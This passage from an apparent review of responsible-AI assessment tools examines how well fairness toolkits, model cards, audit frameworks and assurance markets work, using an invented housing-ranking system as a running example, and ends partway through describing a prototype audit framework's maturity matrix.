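The tools cover stakeholder groups even more unevenly. Of the 82 tools, 78.0% address developers and 53.7% address designers, but only 18.3% address leaders, 11.0% end-users and 9.8% affected communities. None helps end-users judge whether a system is worth having. Only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, helps affected communities do so, by bringing members of the public into decisions about a proposed system. Many of the other tools for communities are for monitoring, such as a browser extension that identifies who might be targeting a user with political advertisements. Housing applicants who had only monitoring tools couldn't object to a ranking until caseworkers were already using it.

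RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper based on a workshop with people from government, industry and research, makes the same complaint that toolkits mostly address how to use AI and rarely whether to use it at all. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues sorted 390 tools for AI audits and found only 45 for discovering harms. These help an auditor decide what to investigate, for instance by collecting reports of past incidents.

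These figures show where people have built tools, not where organisations need them. The housing agency needs one decent method for deciding whether to buy ranking software, so the 14 tools (17.1%) in the table might be plenty. The 49 modelling tools (59.8%) may include many competing ways to calculate the same thing. Academics also find it easier to publish a new fairness algorithm than a good set of questions for a city official, so some imbalance would exist even if every stage were well served.

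Kuehnert and colleagues' better argument for tools that span the whole lifecycle is that problems can arise between stages. They cite a study of a child abuse hotline in which different call workers made different decisions from the same algorithmic output. AI Fairness 360 could show that the housing model's scores are fair, and caseworkers could still use them unfairly. An organisation that picked the best tool for each stage might miss this kind of problem.

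By their count, only two of the validated tools cover every stage. These are the accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and Microsoft's fairness checklist. (Their appendix also lists a review article under every stage, which they evidently didn't count.) The appendix lists neither tool as being for end-users or affected communities. So none of the 82 meets the second requirement of covering every stage for all six groups.

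### What counts as a test

Of the 226 tools, 82 (36.3%) came with some validation. The paper lists 151 without any, but this must be an error, since 226 minus 82 is 144.

Kuehnert and colleagues set a low bar for counting a tool as tested, accepting a pilot in a real organisation, a test of the code or a made-up example. Model cards qualified with two hypothetical case studies. Although a made-up example can show a reader how to fill in the form, it can't show whether anyone builds a better model as a result. Going by what the tools' creators published, the share with evidence of real effects must therefore be well below 36.3%.

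A tool counts as "unvalidated" if its own documentation mentions no validation, even if other researchers tested it later. Kuehnert and colleagues defend this rule because busy organisations are unlikely to look for further studies. That is probably true, so the figure is a reasonable guide to what a buyer will know, though a poor guide to how many of the tools work.

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, looked more closely at what the tests involve. In late 2022 they found 243 tools and discarded 98, mostly because these were too abstract, too narrow or not really tools. From the remaining 145 they picked 27 for variety, including ten software toolkits, six kinds of documentation and five workshop guides. They read 37 publications about the 27 tools.

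Most of the evaluations were small studies of usability. Only four publications discuss effectiveness directly, and they don't get very far:

- One tried out a workshop guide in a classroom and reported its "initial effectiveness".
- Another did much the same across a series of pilot workshops.
- A third asserts that its guide has an impact on society because it is effective at getting people to explore ethical questions.
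- The last points out that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

In many of the software studies, one person works alone in a programming notebook on a public dataset, such as US census records from 1994. The participants are often students or people the researchers already know. Researchers can learn from this setup whether someone understands a chart, but it leaves out most of what happens in an organisation. At the housing vendor, a developer who found a gap for disabled applicants would still have to persuade a manager to delay the launch. One study tried to include the team by telling participants they were its decision-maker and giving them a colleague's analysis to review, but there was nobody who could argue with them.

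Berman and colleagues also question the common goal of designing tools to fit into existing work and require little or no code. Tool creators often promise this convenience and evaluate their tools on it, but there would be little need for the tools if existing ways of working were good enough. A tool that made developers stop for two days to talk to housing applicants might do the most good, even though it would rate poorly on convenience.

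Berman and colleagues chose their sample for breadth, so four out of 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. They also read only public documents, and companies may have better evaluations that they haven't published. Still, the pattern is so consistent that a larger sample would be unlikely to overturn it.

Berman and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from education, where the US government runs a What Works Clearinghouse that reviews the evidence for teaching methods. Some of these methods don't require a randomised trial. In a *difference-in-differences* study, researchers compare the change in a group that adopted something with the change over the same period in a group that didn't. Suppose teams that adopt a fairness checklist go from fixing two faults a year to fixing five, while other teams go from two to four:

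estimated effect = (5 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 1 extra fault fixed per team per year

A before-and-after comparison would have put the checklist's effect at three. Comparing the changes in the two groups assumes that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the keenest teams adopt the checklist first. This method would still be a large improvement on what exists, and much cheaper than the multi-year randomised study that Kim and colleagues describe.

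Even a fairly serious trial can produce limited evidence, as one project in the RAi UK paper shows. Delivery managers at Kainos, a software company, used a deck of responsible-innovation prompt cards in their real projects, and researchers surveyed them weekly for eight weeks. The managers liked the cards and said they led to questions about whether AI was the right tool for a job, but worried about the extra time and how clients might react. Using the cards in real projects is a better test than a made-up example, but the evidence is what the managers said about them, there was no comparison group, and RAi UK funded the project.

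### Tools that recommend doubtful methods

A tool can cover the right stage and pass a usability test but still contain a poor method. In *Risky Analysis*, a review for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) looked for this problem in tools that governments and international bodies publish or promote. Of the 18 tools they examined in depth, seven (38.9%) "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised.

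Two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, are meant to explain why a model produced a particular output. SHAP gives each input a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. For one housing applicant, it might give +0.9 for past evictions and −0.2 for having a job. It adapts a formula from game theory for dividing credit among players, and the person running it has to decide which inputs count as players. LIME takes random samples close to the applicant's case and fits a simple model to the real model's outputs for those samples. Because the samples are random, a second run on the same applicant can give a different explanation. Both methods describe a complicated model with a simpler one, so they can mislead people about the models that most need explaining.

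The third method is the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines. Even in US hiring, regulators treat it as a first check. Kaye and Dixon object that developers have coded its 80% threshold into software used for other decisions and in other countries.

The housing case shows how crude the threshold can be. Suppose 17% of disabled applicants and 20% of everyone else reach the priority list. The ratio is 0.85, which passes, but with 10,000 disabled applicants, 300 fewer reach the list than would at equal rates. Now suppose there are only 25 disabled applicants and three reach the list, where equal rates would have given five. The ratio is 0.6, which fails badly, but a shortfall of two people could easily be due to chance.

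Combining groups causes another problem, which researchers call "fairness gerrymandering". A model can treat men and women equally, and disabled and non-disabled people equally, while treating disabled women much worse than anyone else. Software that checks one characteristic at a time will miss this.

The criticisms of the methods are sound, but the count of seven out of 18 tools is loose, because it includes any tool that mentions one of these methods. The GAO framework is included only because it names AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider. AI Fairness 360 counts as suspect because the documentation for one of its algorithms cites a 2015 paper that used the 80% threshold. Singapore's financial regulator is on the list too, although one of its documents warned that SHAP and LIME may themselves introduce bias. The OECD's catalogue of tools counts as one tool, even though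 15 of its entries involve the criticised methods.

Singapore's AI Verify is the clearest case, because this government testing software runs SHAP itself. Kaye and Dixon have shown that public bodies pass on methods without checking them very carefully, but they haven't shown that four in ten official tools give bad advice.

### Six well-known tools against the requirements

The table compares six familiar tools against the five process requirements and the criteria for a credible assessor. The entries on stages, groups and evidence for the three tools and the GAO framework come from Kuehnert and colleagues, whose review of 82 tools did not include NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

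| Tool | Process and outcomes | Stages and groups | Instructions and recommendations | Evidence | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Mostly outcomes | Six of nine stages; leaders, developers, end-users, communities | A form to fill in, without grades or advice | Two hypothetical cases | None: developers describe their own model |
| AI Fairness 360 | Outcomes | Three stages; designers, developers, deployers | Software that measures gaps and can shrink some | Some validation | None, but an outsider with the data can run it |
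| Microsoft's fairness checklist | Mostly process | All nine stages; designers, developers, deployers | Questions; a skipped item suggests what to do next | Some validation | None: teams answer for themselves |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Mostly process | Broad coverage | Broad guidance | Not among the 82 | Mainly internal, though outsiders can use it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | The organisation more than any one system | Requirements that a certifier can check | Not among the 82 | Separate rules on certifiers' independence and competence |
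| GAO framework | Probably both | All nine stages; leaders, designers, deployers | Questions and procedures for auditors | Some validation | Written for auditors |

None of the six meets every requirement. If anything, the coverage entries overstate what the tools cover. Kuehnert and colleagues say in their text that model cards address statistical modelling, but their appendix lists the cards under six stages. A form section that mentions the training data does little to examine how the data were collected.

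It would be surprising if a tool met all five process requirements. Suppose a third of tools met each requirement, independently of the others. Only one tool in 243 would then meet all five, so a collection of 226 would probably contain one or none. The one-third figure is invented, but few tools will meet every requirement on a long list. Finding that no single tool does everything is therefore weak evidence about whether a sensible combination would.

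The last column is also rather unfair to most of the tools, because independence is a property of the people who use a form rather than of the form itself. Accounting has separate rules for what goes into the accounts and for the conduct of the people who check them, and nobody faults the first set for leaving out the second. ISO/IEC 42001 does well in this column because other standards regulate its certifiers. In principle, a government could write similar rules for people who use the GAO framework or even a checklist.

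It is fairer to ask whether an outsider could use each tool. An assessor who obtained the housing model's predictions and the applicants' group labels could run AI Fairness 360 as the vendor would, and the GAO's questions are meant for auditors. Microsoft's checklist would be harder for an outsider to use because it relies on discussion within a team. None of the six gives an assessor a right of access, so the assessor would still need the vendor's cooperation or a law requiring the vendor to grant access.

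### Tools for outside assessors

Kuehnert and colleagues could hardly have found out whether tools for outside assessors are lacking, because they excluded works for roles outside the organisation and counted auditors as deployers. A tool for an outside auditor was therefore either left out or listed under another role. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, designed for audits under New York City's law on hiring software, appears as a tool for developers and deployers. "Auditing the AI Auditors" appears under developers alone. This sorting becomes a problem when the review's figures are used to support an argument about third parties.

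Ojewale and colleagues did look for tools that outsiders use. They began with 148 tools from audit studies, news articles, government reports and their own interviews with auditors. They then searched for more in the categories with few examples until they stopped finding new kinds of tool. By September 2023 they had 390. They labelled each one as meant for internal auditors, external auditors or both. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract on the same study, gives a total of over 400.

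They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for changes afterwards. They searched hardest for the kinds of tools they had found least of, so the search probably didn't cause the shortage, although the exact proportions don't mean much. Berman and colleagues' smaller sample also contains three tools for third-party review.

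Outside assessors do have tools, but too few for finding problems at the start of their work and getting them fixed at the end. An assessor of the housing software could find a dozen ways to calculate a selection ratio, but little help in learning that caseworkers quietly skip applicants without a phone number, or in getting the vendor to act on a bad report. The Carnegie Mellon framework's interviews might help reveal what caseworkers do. The framework would do less to get the vendor to act, since it relies on the organisation wanting to improve.

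Kim and colleagues acknowledge that end-to-end frameworks for audits already exist and name two as notable exceptions, one for internal audits and the other the New York framework. They don't name the GAO's framework, although Kuehnert and colleagues recommend it as an example of a tool that considers the whole lifecycle. The two papers have the same two lead authors, who first identified the gap and then built something to fill it. That doesn't make their counts wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to check whether the GAO framework already fills most of the gap.

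A test could settle this by having one group of assessors look for planted faults using the GAO's questions and another group using the Carnegie Mellon materials. If the GAO group did about as well, the case for a new framework would rest only on what it adds in grading and reporting.

### What the counts leave out

The biggest omission in Kuehnert and colleagues' review is how much people use each tool. It gives a widely cited template and an obscure script the same weight. Suppose each of the 82 validated tools had 100 users and each of the 144 others had one. About two-thirds of the tools would be unvalidated, but 98% of users would be using a validated one. It is just as possible that most people use a popular tool that nobody has tested.

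The limited evidence available suggests low use. Berman and colleagues tried to choose tools that people had adopted, looking for signs such as citations, copies of the code and reports from companies, but still found no evidence of use for seven of the 27. The OECD's catalogue listed 939 tools on 31 July 2025, and RAi UK sees little evidence that any of them are widely used. If that is right, researchers should start by testing the few tools that organisations rely on, because testing the rest of the catalogue would mostly be a waste of effort.

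Tools also go out of date. In another RAi UK project, a team wrote a guide to transparency rules for small companies but lacked the capacity to keep updating it as the rules changed. The reviews have aged too. The search by Berman and colleagues ended in 2022, and those by Ojewale and colleagues and by Kaye and Dixon ended in 2023. Their counts can't show whether good tools now exist for assessing AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most of the searches were in English. Ojewale and colleagues tried some in other languages, found no new tools, and concluded that they had probably missed some.

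### Failing at a job and never having had it

The claim that existing tools "fall short" covers two complaints. One is that some tools do badly at what they were built to do. Model cards are supposed to serve affected communities, among others, but Kuehnert and colleagues cite research suggesting that the cards' emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms. AI Verify would be another example if its explanations misled readers. Most of the recurring weaknesses RAi UK lists are of this kind, including broad principles that are hard to apply and "checkbox compliance" that gives a false sense of security. The list gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common each weakness is.

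Other tools fall short only in that they don't provide assurance, which nobody promised they would. AI Fairness 360 doesn't include interviews with caseworkers, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't include tests of models. A vendor is at fault if it presents a certificate to a buyer as proof that the ranking is accurate.

These complaints call for different remedies. A tool that doesn't work needs testing and repair, whether or not third-party assurance becomes common, while one that does a limited job well can become part of a larger assessment. The assessor of the housing software could treat the vendor's model card as a list of claims to check, calculate selection rates with AI Fairness 360, and use the GAO's questions to interview the people who built the system. The assessor would then have to decide how much a careful design process makes up for a selection ratio of 0.6, and a second assessor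 with the same evidence might decide differently.

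## Studies of tool users, assessors and buyers

A few researchers have watched developers use responsible-AI tools. Others have interviewed people who read the resulting documents, carry out assessments or might pay for assessments. Most of these studies are small, and the main studies of users date from 2020 to 2024. The studies help explain why a sensible tool can have little effect. Many of the reasons involve employers, lawyers and customers rather than the tool.

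### Developers and fairness toolkits

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, recruited people who had run into fairness problems at work but had never used fairness software. Each participant received data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to find those who needed extra tutoring. In an hour-long interview, participants then explored AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, a similar open-source library that began at Microsoft. They chose one and tried to check and repair their model with it while thinking aloud. Eleven of the 41 people who answered the recruitment advertisement finished the study.

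Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive columns such as sex or address, and none of the seven considered whether other columns might carry the same information. Researchers call this mistake "fairness through unawareness". Suppose the housing model has learned from old cases to favour applicants who phone every week, which 10% of disabled applicants and 20% of everyone else do. If the model puts exactly those callers on the priority list, the selection ratio is 0.5, even though the model has no data on who is disabled. If the vendor has also deleted the disability column from its test data, nobody can calculate the ratio.

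The software also changed the problem people tried to solve. Seven participants started out predicting a number, but five of them switched to sorting people into categories when they found that both libraries gave more help with that. Only two people in the study objected to letting the toolkit's features determine the problem they worked on.

This is one way a metric comes to stand in for the goal. The housing tool produces a ranking, but a vendor could reduce it to "on the priority list or not" to suit the software, and find that 20% of each group makes the list, a perfect ratio of 1. But if most of the disabled applicants on the list are near the bottom and the agency runs out of flats halfway down, few of them will be housed.

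When writing code, most participants pasted examples from the documentation. Only one tried to reason about what the choice of fairness measure or sensitive characteristic would imply. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that half an hour with two unfamiliar libraries would make most people hurry, but participants said they would do the same in their jobs. Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, in which 14 of 24 people said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

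Ten of the eleven participants said a toolkit must fit into their existing workflow before their company would adopt it. Developers will ignore a toolkit that takes a week to learn, but they can use one that runs in two minutes without thinking the problem through. As a compromise, Deng and colleagues suggest that the software warn users who are about to make a common mistake. A message shown whenever a user drops a sensitive column would take little work to build, though Deng and colleagues did not test one.

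A warning would do less to address problems with the employer. Of 31 survey respondents, five said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it had none and 11 weren't sure. Twenty-two of 24 respondents said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness at all. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) similarly reports that recent studies often find institutional barriers to be a key obstacle. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists organisational culture and the power to act among four common barriers in the literature.

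A study of eleven people is reasonably good at revealing that a mistake happens. If one developer in ten makes a particular mistake, the chance that a random group of eleven includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69

It is much worse at measuring how common the mistake is. Seven out of eleven is 64%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 89%. That interval assumes a random sample, but Deng and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and those contacts' networks. Only 21 of the 71 people who started their survey finished it.

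### Explanations that people trust too much

Developers can also use a tool as its makers intended and draw the wrong conclusion. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur and colleagues, 2020) studied two tools meant to help data scientists understand their models. One was SHAP, the explanation method that Singapore's AI Verify runs. The other was a *generalised additive model* from the software package InterpretML. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a data scientist can plot how the score changes with, for example, an applicant's age.

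Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, observed eleven people trying to uncover such problems with the tools, and then surveyed 197 people. According to a class summary by Jude (2020), the main result is that data scientists tend to over-trust the tools.

For example, suppose a chart for the housing model shows that applicants with zero years at their current address get low scores. A data scientist who trusts the chart might think of a plausible reason, such as that these people have just found somewhere to live. But the old case files might show that clerks entered a zero whenever someone had no address. The chart would accurately show how the model behaves, but the model would have learned something false, and the data scientist's explanation would make that fault harder to find.

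Over-trust can make user ratings an unreliable way to judge tools. People who believe a chart has answered their question will probably rate it highly, so a tool could score well for usability even if it is not very effective. Kaur and colleagues partly avoided this by watching whether people could find problems, much as in a test with planted faults.

### Documents whose readers cannot act on them

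Companies publish model cards and similar documents partly for people outside the company. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) asked 19 such people for their views on these documents. Thirteen worked in civil society and six in law or regulation, and 16 of the 19 were in the United States. In hour-long sessions between July and October 2023, each participant picked one type of document from a list and read a completed example aloud, commenting on it as they read. The list included Google's model cards, Meta's system cards and Microsoft's Transparency Notes, which describe how a product works and where it may fail.

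Participants valued the documents but saw four barriers to using them to protect people from harm:

- The content suits technology companies better than the people whom a system affects.
- Companies can publish documents for their most presentable models and keep quiet about the rest.
- Disclosure doesn't make anyone fix what it reveals.
- Some documents shift responsibility for safe use onto the reader.

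Accuracy figures were one source of frustration. A civil society researcher was glad that a model card addressed differences in error rates but thought communities had other worries about facial recognition: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Another participant found a few of the rules that decide which posts people see in Meta's system card for the Instagram feed, but wanted the full list and suspected that the company had chosen harmless examples.

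Documentation can also come too late to affect how a problem is framed. Participants wanted to know who had framed the problem that a model was supposed to solve, and why. One attorney thought there might sometimes be no real problem, and that the company built the system because it could. If the housing vendor fills in a model card the week before launch, the card can record the decision to predict homelessness within a year, but filling it in will not lead anyone to reopen that decision. A civil society researcher described thin documentation of this sort as a way to get "the boxes checked" while powerful technology is released.

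Even an honest and timely document may reach someone who can't act on it. One attorney read a Transparency Note for software that detects sentiment in text, and thought the stated limitations were so serious that they questioned selling the product at all. A caseworker who reads that the housing model "may perform less well for applicants with incomplete records" can't retrain the model, and may not have permission to depart from its list. The applicants will probably never see the warning.

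Better design could solve some of this. A vendor could write the warning in plain language, say which applicants it concerns, and tell the caseworker to review those cases by hand. But participants pointed out that a company's lawyers may object to any document that shows the company knew about a harm. No template can remove that risk of liability. Participants wanted companies to have safe ways to show unfinished systems to outsiders, which would require changes in law or policy as well as better forms.

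These interviews are good evidence that informed readers found the documents hard to use, but weaker evidence about companies' motives, since an outsider can't know which documents a company has kept private. Kawakami and colleagues worked at Microsoft during the study, and some people refused to take part because a technology company was funding it. The researchers therefore suspect that their participants were friendlier to the industry than most. If so, a broader sample would have been even more critical.

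The more recent *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the gap between advice and practice persists. It finds that commercial software teams already involve stakeholders, for instance through user-centred design, but that what they do differs from what responsible-AI guidance asks for. A vendor might consult caseworkers every fortnight about screen layout without asking any applicants whether the ranking is a good idea.

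### What assessors say about their own work

An outside assessor has more power than most readers, at least if the client cooperates. For *Going pro*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT interviewed 15 people between November 2024 and February 2025. Most carry out assessments, write standards, or train and certify assessors. Those who agreed to be named include the heads of the audit firms Eticas AI and BABL AI, an auditor from ORCAA, and the head of policy at METR, which evaluates advanced models.

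They broadly agreed that an assessor needs to understand data science, law and policy, and corporate risk management. Hardly anyone has deep knowledge of all three, so they preferred teams of specialists. In the housing case, a lawyer would know which groups the law protects, and a statistician would know whether 25 disabled applicants are enough to detect a gap. Someone would also have to explain each specialist's work to the other. Small firms may struggle to afford such a team.

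Skills can also become outdated. One interviewee said that methods for evaluating autonomous AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that impression is even roughly right, a certificate earned by testing software like the housing tool would be weak evidence that someone can assess an agent.

Interviewees criticized standards much as researchers criticize checklists. An assessor working to a yes-or-no standard can confirm that a company has a process without judging whether it is any good. One auditor said a company could satisfy some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 with very little work or an enormous amount, and described the gap as big enough to "build a Walmart between the two". Graded criteria, like those Kim and colleagues use, would help with this, but they would also require more judgment from assessors, so two assessors would disagree more often.

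Interviewees also had a stake in the answers. When asked who should set standards or certify assessors, many suggested their own organisation. One interviewee said that audited AI performs better, but *Going pro* gives no figures for this, and companies that pay for audits may be more careful to begin with. The interviews are more convincing where people spoke against their own interests. For instance, someone who works in assurance admitted that some certificates "just look nice" and that it is hard to tell which ones imply any ability.

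Certification could backfire. Experienced assessors with plenty of clients have little reason to sit an exam, so a certificate might come to suggest that its holder is a beginner. The Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, which would at least let clients know what a holder had studied.

### The UK government's four problems

The UK government's 2025 roadmap groups the difficulties of third-party assessors under quality, skills, access to information and innovation. The government consulted assurance providers, regulators and others, and its description of the skills problem closely matches the interviews. The UK assurance sector employs an estimated 12,500 people, but firms report trouble finding staff with the full range of knowledge they need.

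The government says that customers can't easily tell how good an assurance service is. People can already obtain certificates of competence in AI assurance, but no organisation accredited by UKAS issues them. The government also cites Kaye and Dixon's review as suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use harmful metrics. This overstates the finding, because the review's loose count included tools that only mention a criticised method. The figure is therefore hardly evidence that the quality of assessors is poor, though it could be.

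Assessors say companies often won't give them the information they need. A company may want to protect trade secrets, put delivery ahead of assurance or not realise its system is risky. It may also worry about revealing too much, because nobody has defined what an assessor needs to see. Innovation is the least developed of the four problems. The government says AI is changing quickly and that assessors and developers have few places to research new methods together.

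The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assessors use, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with the professionals because it considers the market too immature for the other two. Process certification can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, certification takes six months to a year on average. Certifying an assessment method now could also suggest that experts agree on it when they don't.

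The planned actions are modest:

| Problem | What the government planned |
|---|---|
| Quality | A consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year and work towards professional certification or registration |
| Skills | A framework of the skills and competencies that assessors need |
| Access to information | A map of what assessors need for each kind of service, leading to best-practice guidelines |
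| Innovation | An £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round in spring 2026 |

Starting with people is sensible, since someone who understands statistics can learn a new test. The plan for access looks weakest. A clear list of what assessors need would reassure vendors who are afraid of sharing too much, but it wouldn't make those with something to hide cooperate. The government says it will explore ways to put the guidelines into practice, but it doesn't promise assessors any right of access.

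A voluntary code of ethics also needs a way to deal with people who break it. In *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* (2026), Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, recommends public registers of assessors, complaints procedures, peer review and published disciplinary outcomes. It would also require assessors to carry professional insurance once insurers offer it. The housing agency could then look up an assessor and see whether any complaints against them had been upheld, which would be more informative than the wording of a code.

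### Why few organisations buy assurance

Better-qualified assessors will make little difference if nobody hires them. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* (Resaro, 2026), the fourth report in a series with Partnership on AI, describes buyers who have seen a demonstration, a benchmark score and the vendor's claims, but typically have no independent evidence that the product works. Car buyers can look up a crash-test rating, but the AI market lacks the infrastructure that would let buyers demand similar evidence, so vendors who decline to provide it lose no business.

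Benchmarks are a poor substitute because they test a model on fixed data under controlled conditions. Resaro gives the example of a medical transcription tool that does well on clean studio recordings but then has to handle accents, background noise and interrupted sentences in a hospital. Vendors also have a reason to improve the score rather than the product. Deng and colleagues saw developers reshape a problem to suit the available measure, and vendors across the market may be doing the same.

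Resaro is an assurance firm, and the report promotes the firm's own testing framework. Resaro tried the framework on a chatbot for official statistics, a legal research assistant and a maritime surveillance system. TechTouch Asia's *Resaro, Partnership on AI further AI quality assurance discussion at ATxSummit* (2026) describes the results as a clear basis for deployment decisions that vendor benchmarks could not provide. Three cases reported by the firm that designed the framework can't show that it finds more faults than another would. Resaro's description of buyers is more persuasive because others describe them similarly.

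Sources disagree about whether the market is short of assessors or customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT cite evidence that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, by Frontier Economics, reports its interviewees' view that supply lags behind *possible* demand. Both could be true, because assessors may have too few paying clients today and still be too few to serve every organisation that would benefit. Forecasts depend heavily on whether they count actual or possible demand. The UK market was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Frontier Economics estimates that it could be worth £6.53 billion a year by 2035 if recent growth continues, while the government's roadmap gives over £18.8 billion if barriers to the wide adoption of AI disappear.

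*Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* (Pratt, 2026) attributes weak demand for assurance to unclear regulation, fear of exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of both the risks and what assurance can offer. A UK government market analysis likewise found that buyers' poor understanding of AI risks, regulation and the value of assurance limits demand. Assessors told Partnership on AI that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. The housing agency would be wrong to skip this monitoring, because it can't learn whether the ranking found the right people until months after caseworkers start using it.

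Much of this evidence comes from people who sell or promote assurance. A seller tends to blame a lost sale on the customer's ignorance, but the customer may have understood the offer and decided it wasn't worth the money. Imperial College London's research on defence and security buyers gives a more practical picture. It found that confusion over what providers offer, barriers to sharing information, culture, lack of funding and slow procurement hold back demand. These organisations turn to third parties partly because they are short of skilled staff and want independent testing.

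Researchers could test the ignorance theory fairly cheaply by sending a random half of city agencies a short guide to past AI failures and available assurance services, then comparing how many agencies in each half commissioned an assessment within a year. If the guide made no difference, lack of awareness would probably not be the main obstacle.

Many people in the field would prefer a law. Pratt reports that at a workshop in Glasgow in March 2026, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation as a promising way to raise demand, and 41% chose greater transparency through registers of AI uses and incident reports. Assurance providers told the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, that regulators could help increase demand. These groups would gain from compulsory assurance, or at least already believe in assurance, so their support is weak evidence that the benefits would exceed the costs. One auditor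 interviewed for *Going pro* wanted mandatory annual audits from 2027, so that companies would prepare for them all year round. Another interviewee warned that demanding rules can let the largest accounting firms take over the market.

Insurance is a possible alternative, because an insurer could charge less to cover a system that an assessor has examined. But Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (2026) concludes that it is "not a ready-made lever". Insurers need a more developed assurance market before they can do much to increase demand, and insurance would mainly address legal liability. An applicant who waits an extra year for a flat because of a bad ranking may have no legal claim to insure against.

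### Better tools and better incentives

Frontier Economics names four market barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. The first two help distinguish problems that better tools could fix from those they couldn't.

An information asymmetry exists when the seller knows more about quality than the buyer does. Suppose a careful assessment of the housing tool costs £40,000, a superficial one costs £5,000, and the agency can't tell the reports apart. The vendor then has a strong incentive to buy the superficial one, and careful assessors will lose business. The agency could tell them apart if a standard report format disclosed which tests the assessor ran, on what data and with what access. This is largely a problem of tools and standards, but the format would only help if someone at the agency read the report.

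A positive externality is a benefit that goes to someone other than the person who pays. Say the careful assessment would cost £40,000, bring the vendor £25,000 in extra sales, and save the agency and its applicants £60,000 by catching errors. The total benefit of £85,000 is more than twice the cost, but the vendor would lose £15,000 by commissioning the assessment. Training the vendor's staff to appreciate assurance wouldn't change these amounts.

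Better tools could still help by reducing the price of an assessment. If software and templates cut the assessor's bill to £20,000, the vendor would gain £5,000 overall. The agency could also make the assessment worthwhile for the vendor by paying part of the bill or by refusing bids without an independent report. But a lower price would attract only vendors who expect a good result. A vendor who suspects that the ranking is faulty would decline even a free assessment, because proof of the fault would lose it sales.

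## A prototype built to meet the requirements, and its two pilots

Kim and colleagues built a prototype to meet their five requirements. It consists of a responsibility matrix, a set of interview questions, a grading table called a maturity matrix, and a template for the final report. They tried it on two real AI systems and then described it to six experts. The prototype is detailed enough for an outside firm to use, but the pilots tested only about half of it.

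### How an assessment runs

An assessor starts by finding a named person for each of the six stakeholder groups. At the invented housing vendor, a product manager might be the designer, and one engineer might be both developer and deployer. This step can reveal problems before the first interview, for example if nobody at the vendor can say who is responsible for deployment.

The responsibility matrix is a grid for recording how involved each group should be at each point in the system's life. It merges the seven lifecycle stages into five columns, which makes 30 cells. Kim and colleagues leave all 30 blank because they think the right division of work depends on the system. They expect some groups to have a lot of responsibility at particular stages in almost every system, such as developers during statistical modelling, and they wrote more interview questions for those combinations.

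Leaving the grid blank is reasonable, but someone has to fill it in before a team can earn the top grade for stakeholder engagement, which requires involving each group in the way the matrix prescribes. A vendor that fills in the grid sets its own target, and if assessors do it instead, two of them could set different targets for the same vendor.

In the interviews, the assessor asks most people the same general questions about every stage, such as which tools they used and who should own the key decisions. Each group also has its own "main questions", plus follow-ups if there is time. Leaders have ten main questions, affected communities two and end-users one. This is lopsided for a process required to cover every group, even though end-users also answer the general questions.

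Some of the most useful questions are optional. If time permits, the assessor asks developers "How does the model perform across different groups?" and asks leaders which alternatives to AI they considered. An assessor who ran short of time at the housing vendor could leave without raising either subject.

The assessor also collects artefacts, meaning the data, source code, trained models and documentation. Assessors filling in the team's report form, DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, grade the process from the interviews and the outcomes from the artefacts. The assessor can then compare an engineer's account of the data with the data itself.

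### Grading with the maturity matrix

The report template lists 41 subcategories, from the system's purpose to the plan for updating it. The assessor grades each one twice, once for process and once for outcomes, as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. In shortened form, this is the row on whether a team considered alternatives before deciding to use AI:

| Grade | Process | Outcome |
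|---|---|---|
| Lagging | The team considered neither the existing approach nor any simpler alternative | No reason to believe the AI system would beat the status quo |
| Basic | The team considered the existing approach as a baseline | Some reason to believe it would beat the status quo |
| Intermediate | The team also explored some simple non-AI alternatives, in limited depth | Strong reason to believe it would beat the status quo, and some reason to believe it would beat simple alternatives |
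| Industry-Leading | The team explored a "sufficient number" of non-AI alternatives in great depth | Strong reason to believe it would beat both |

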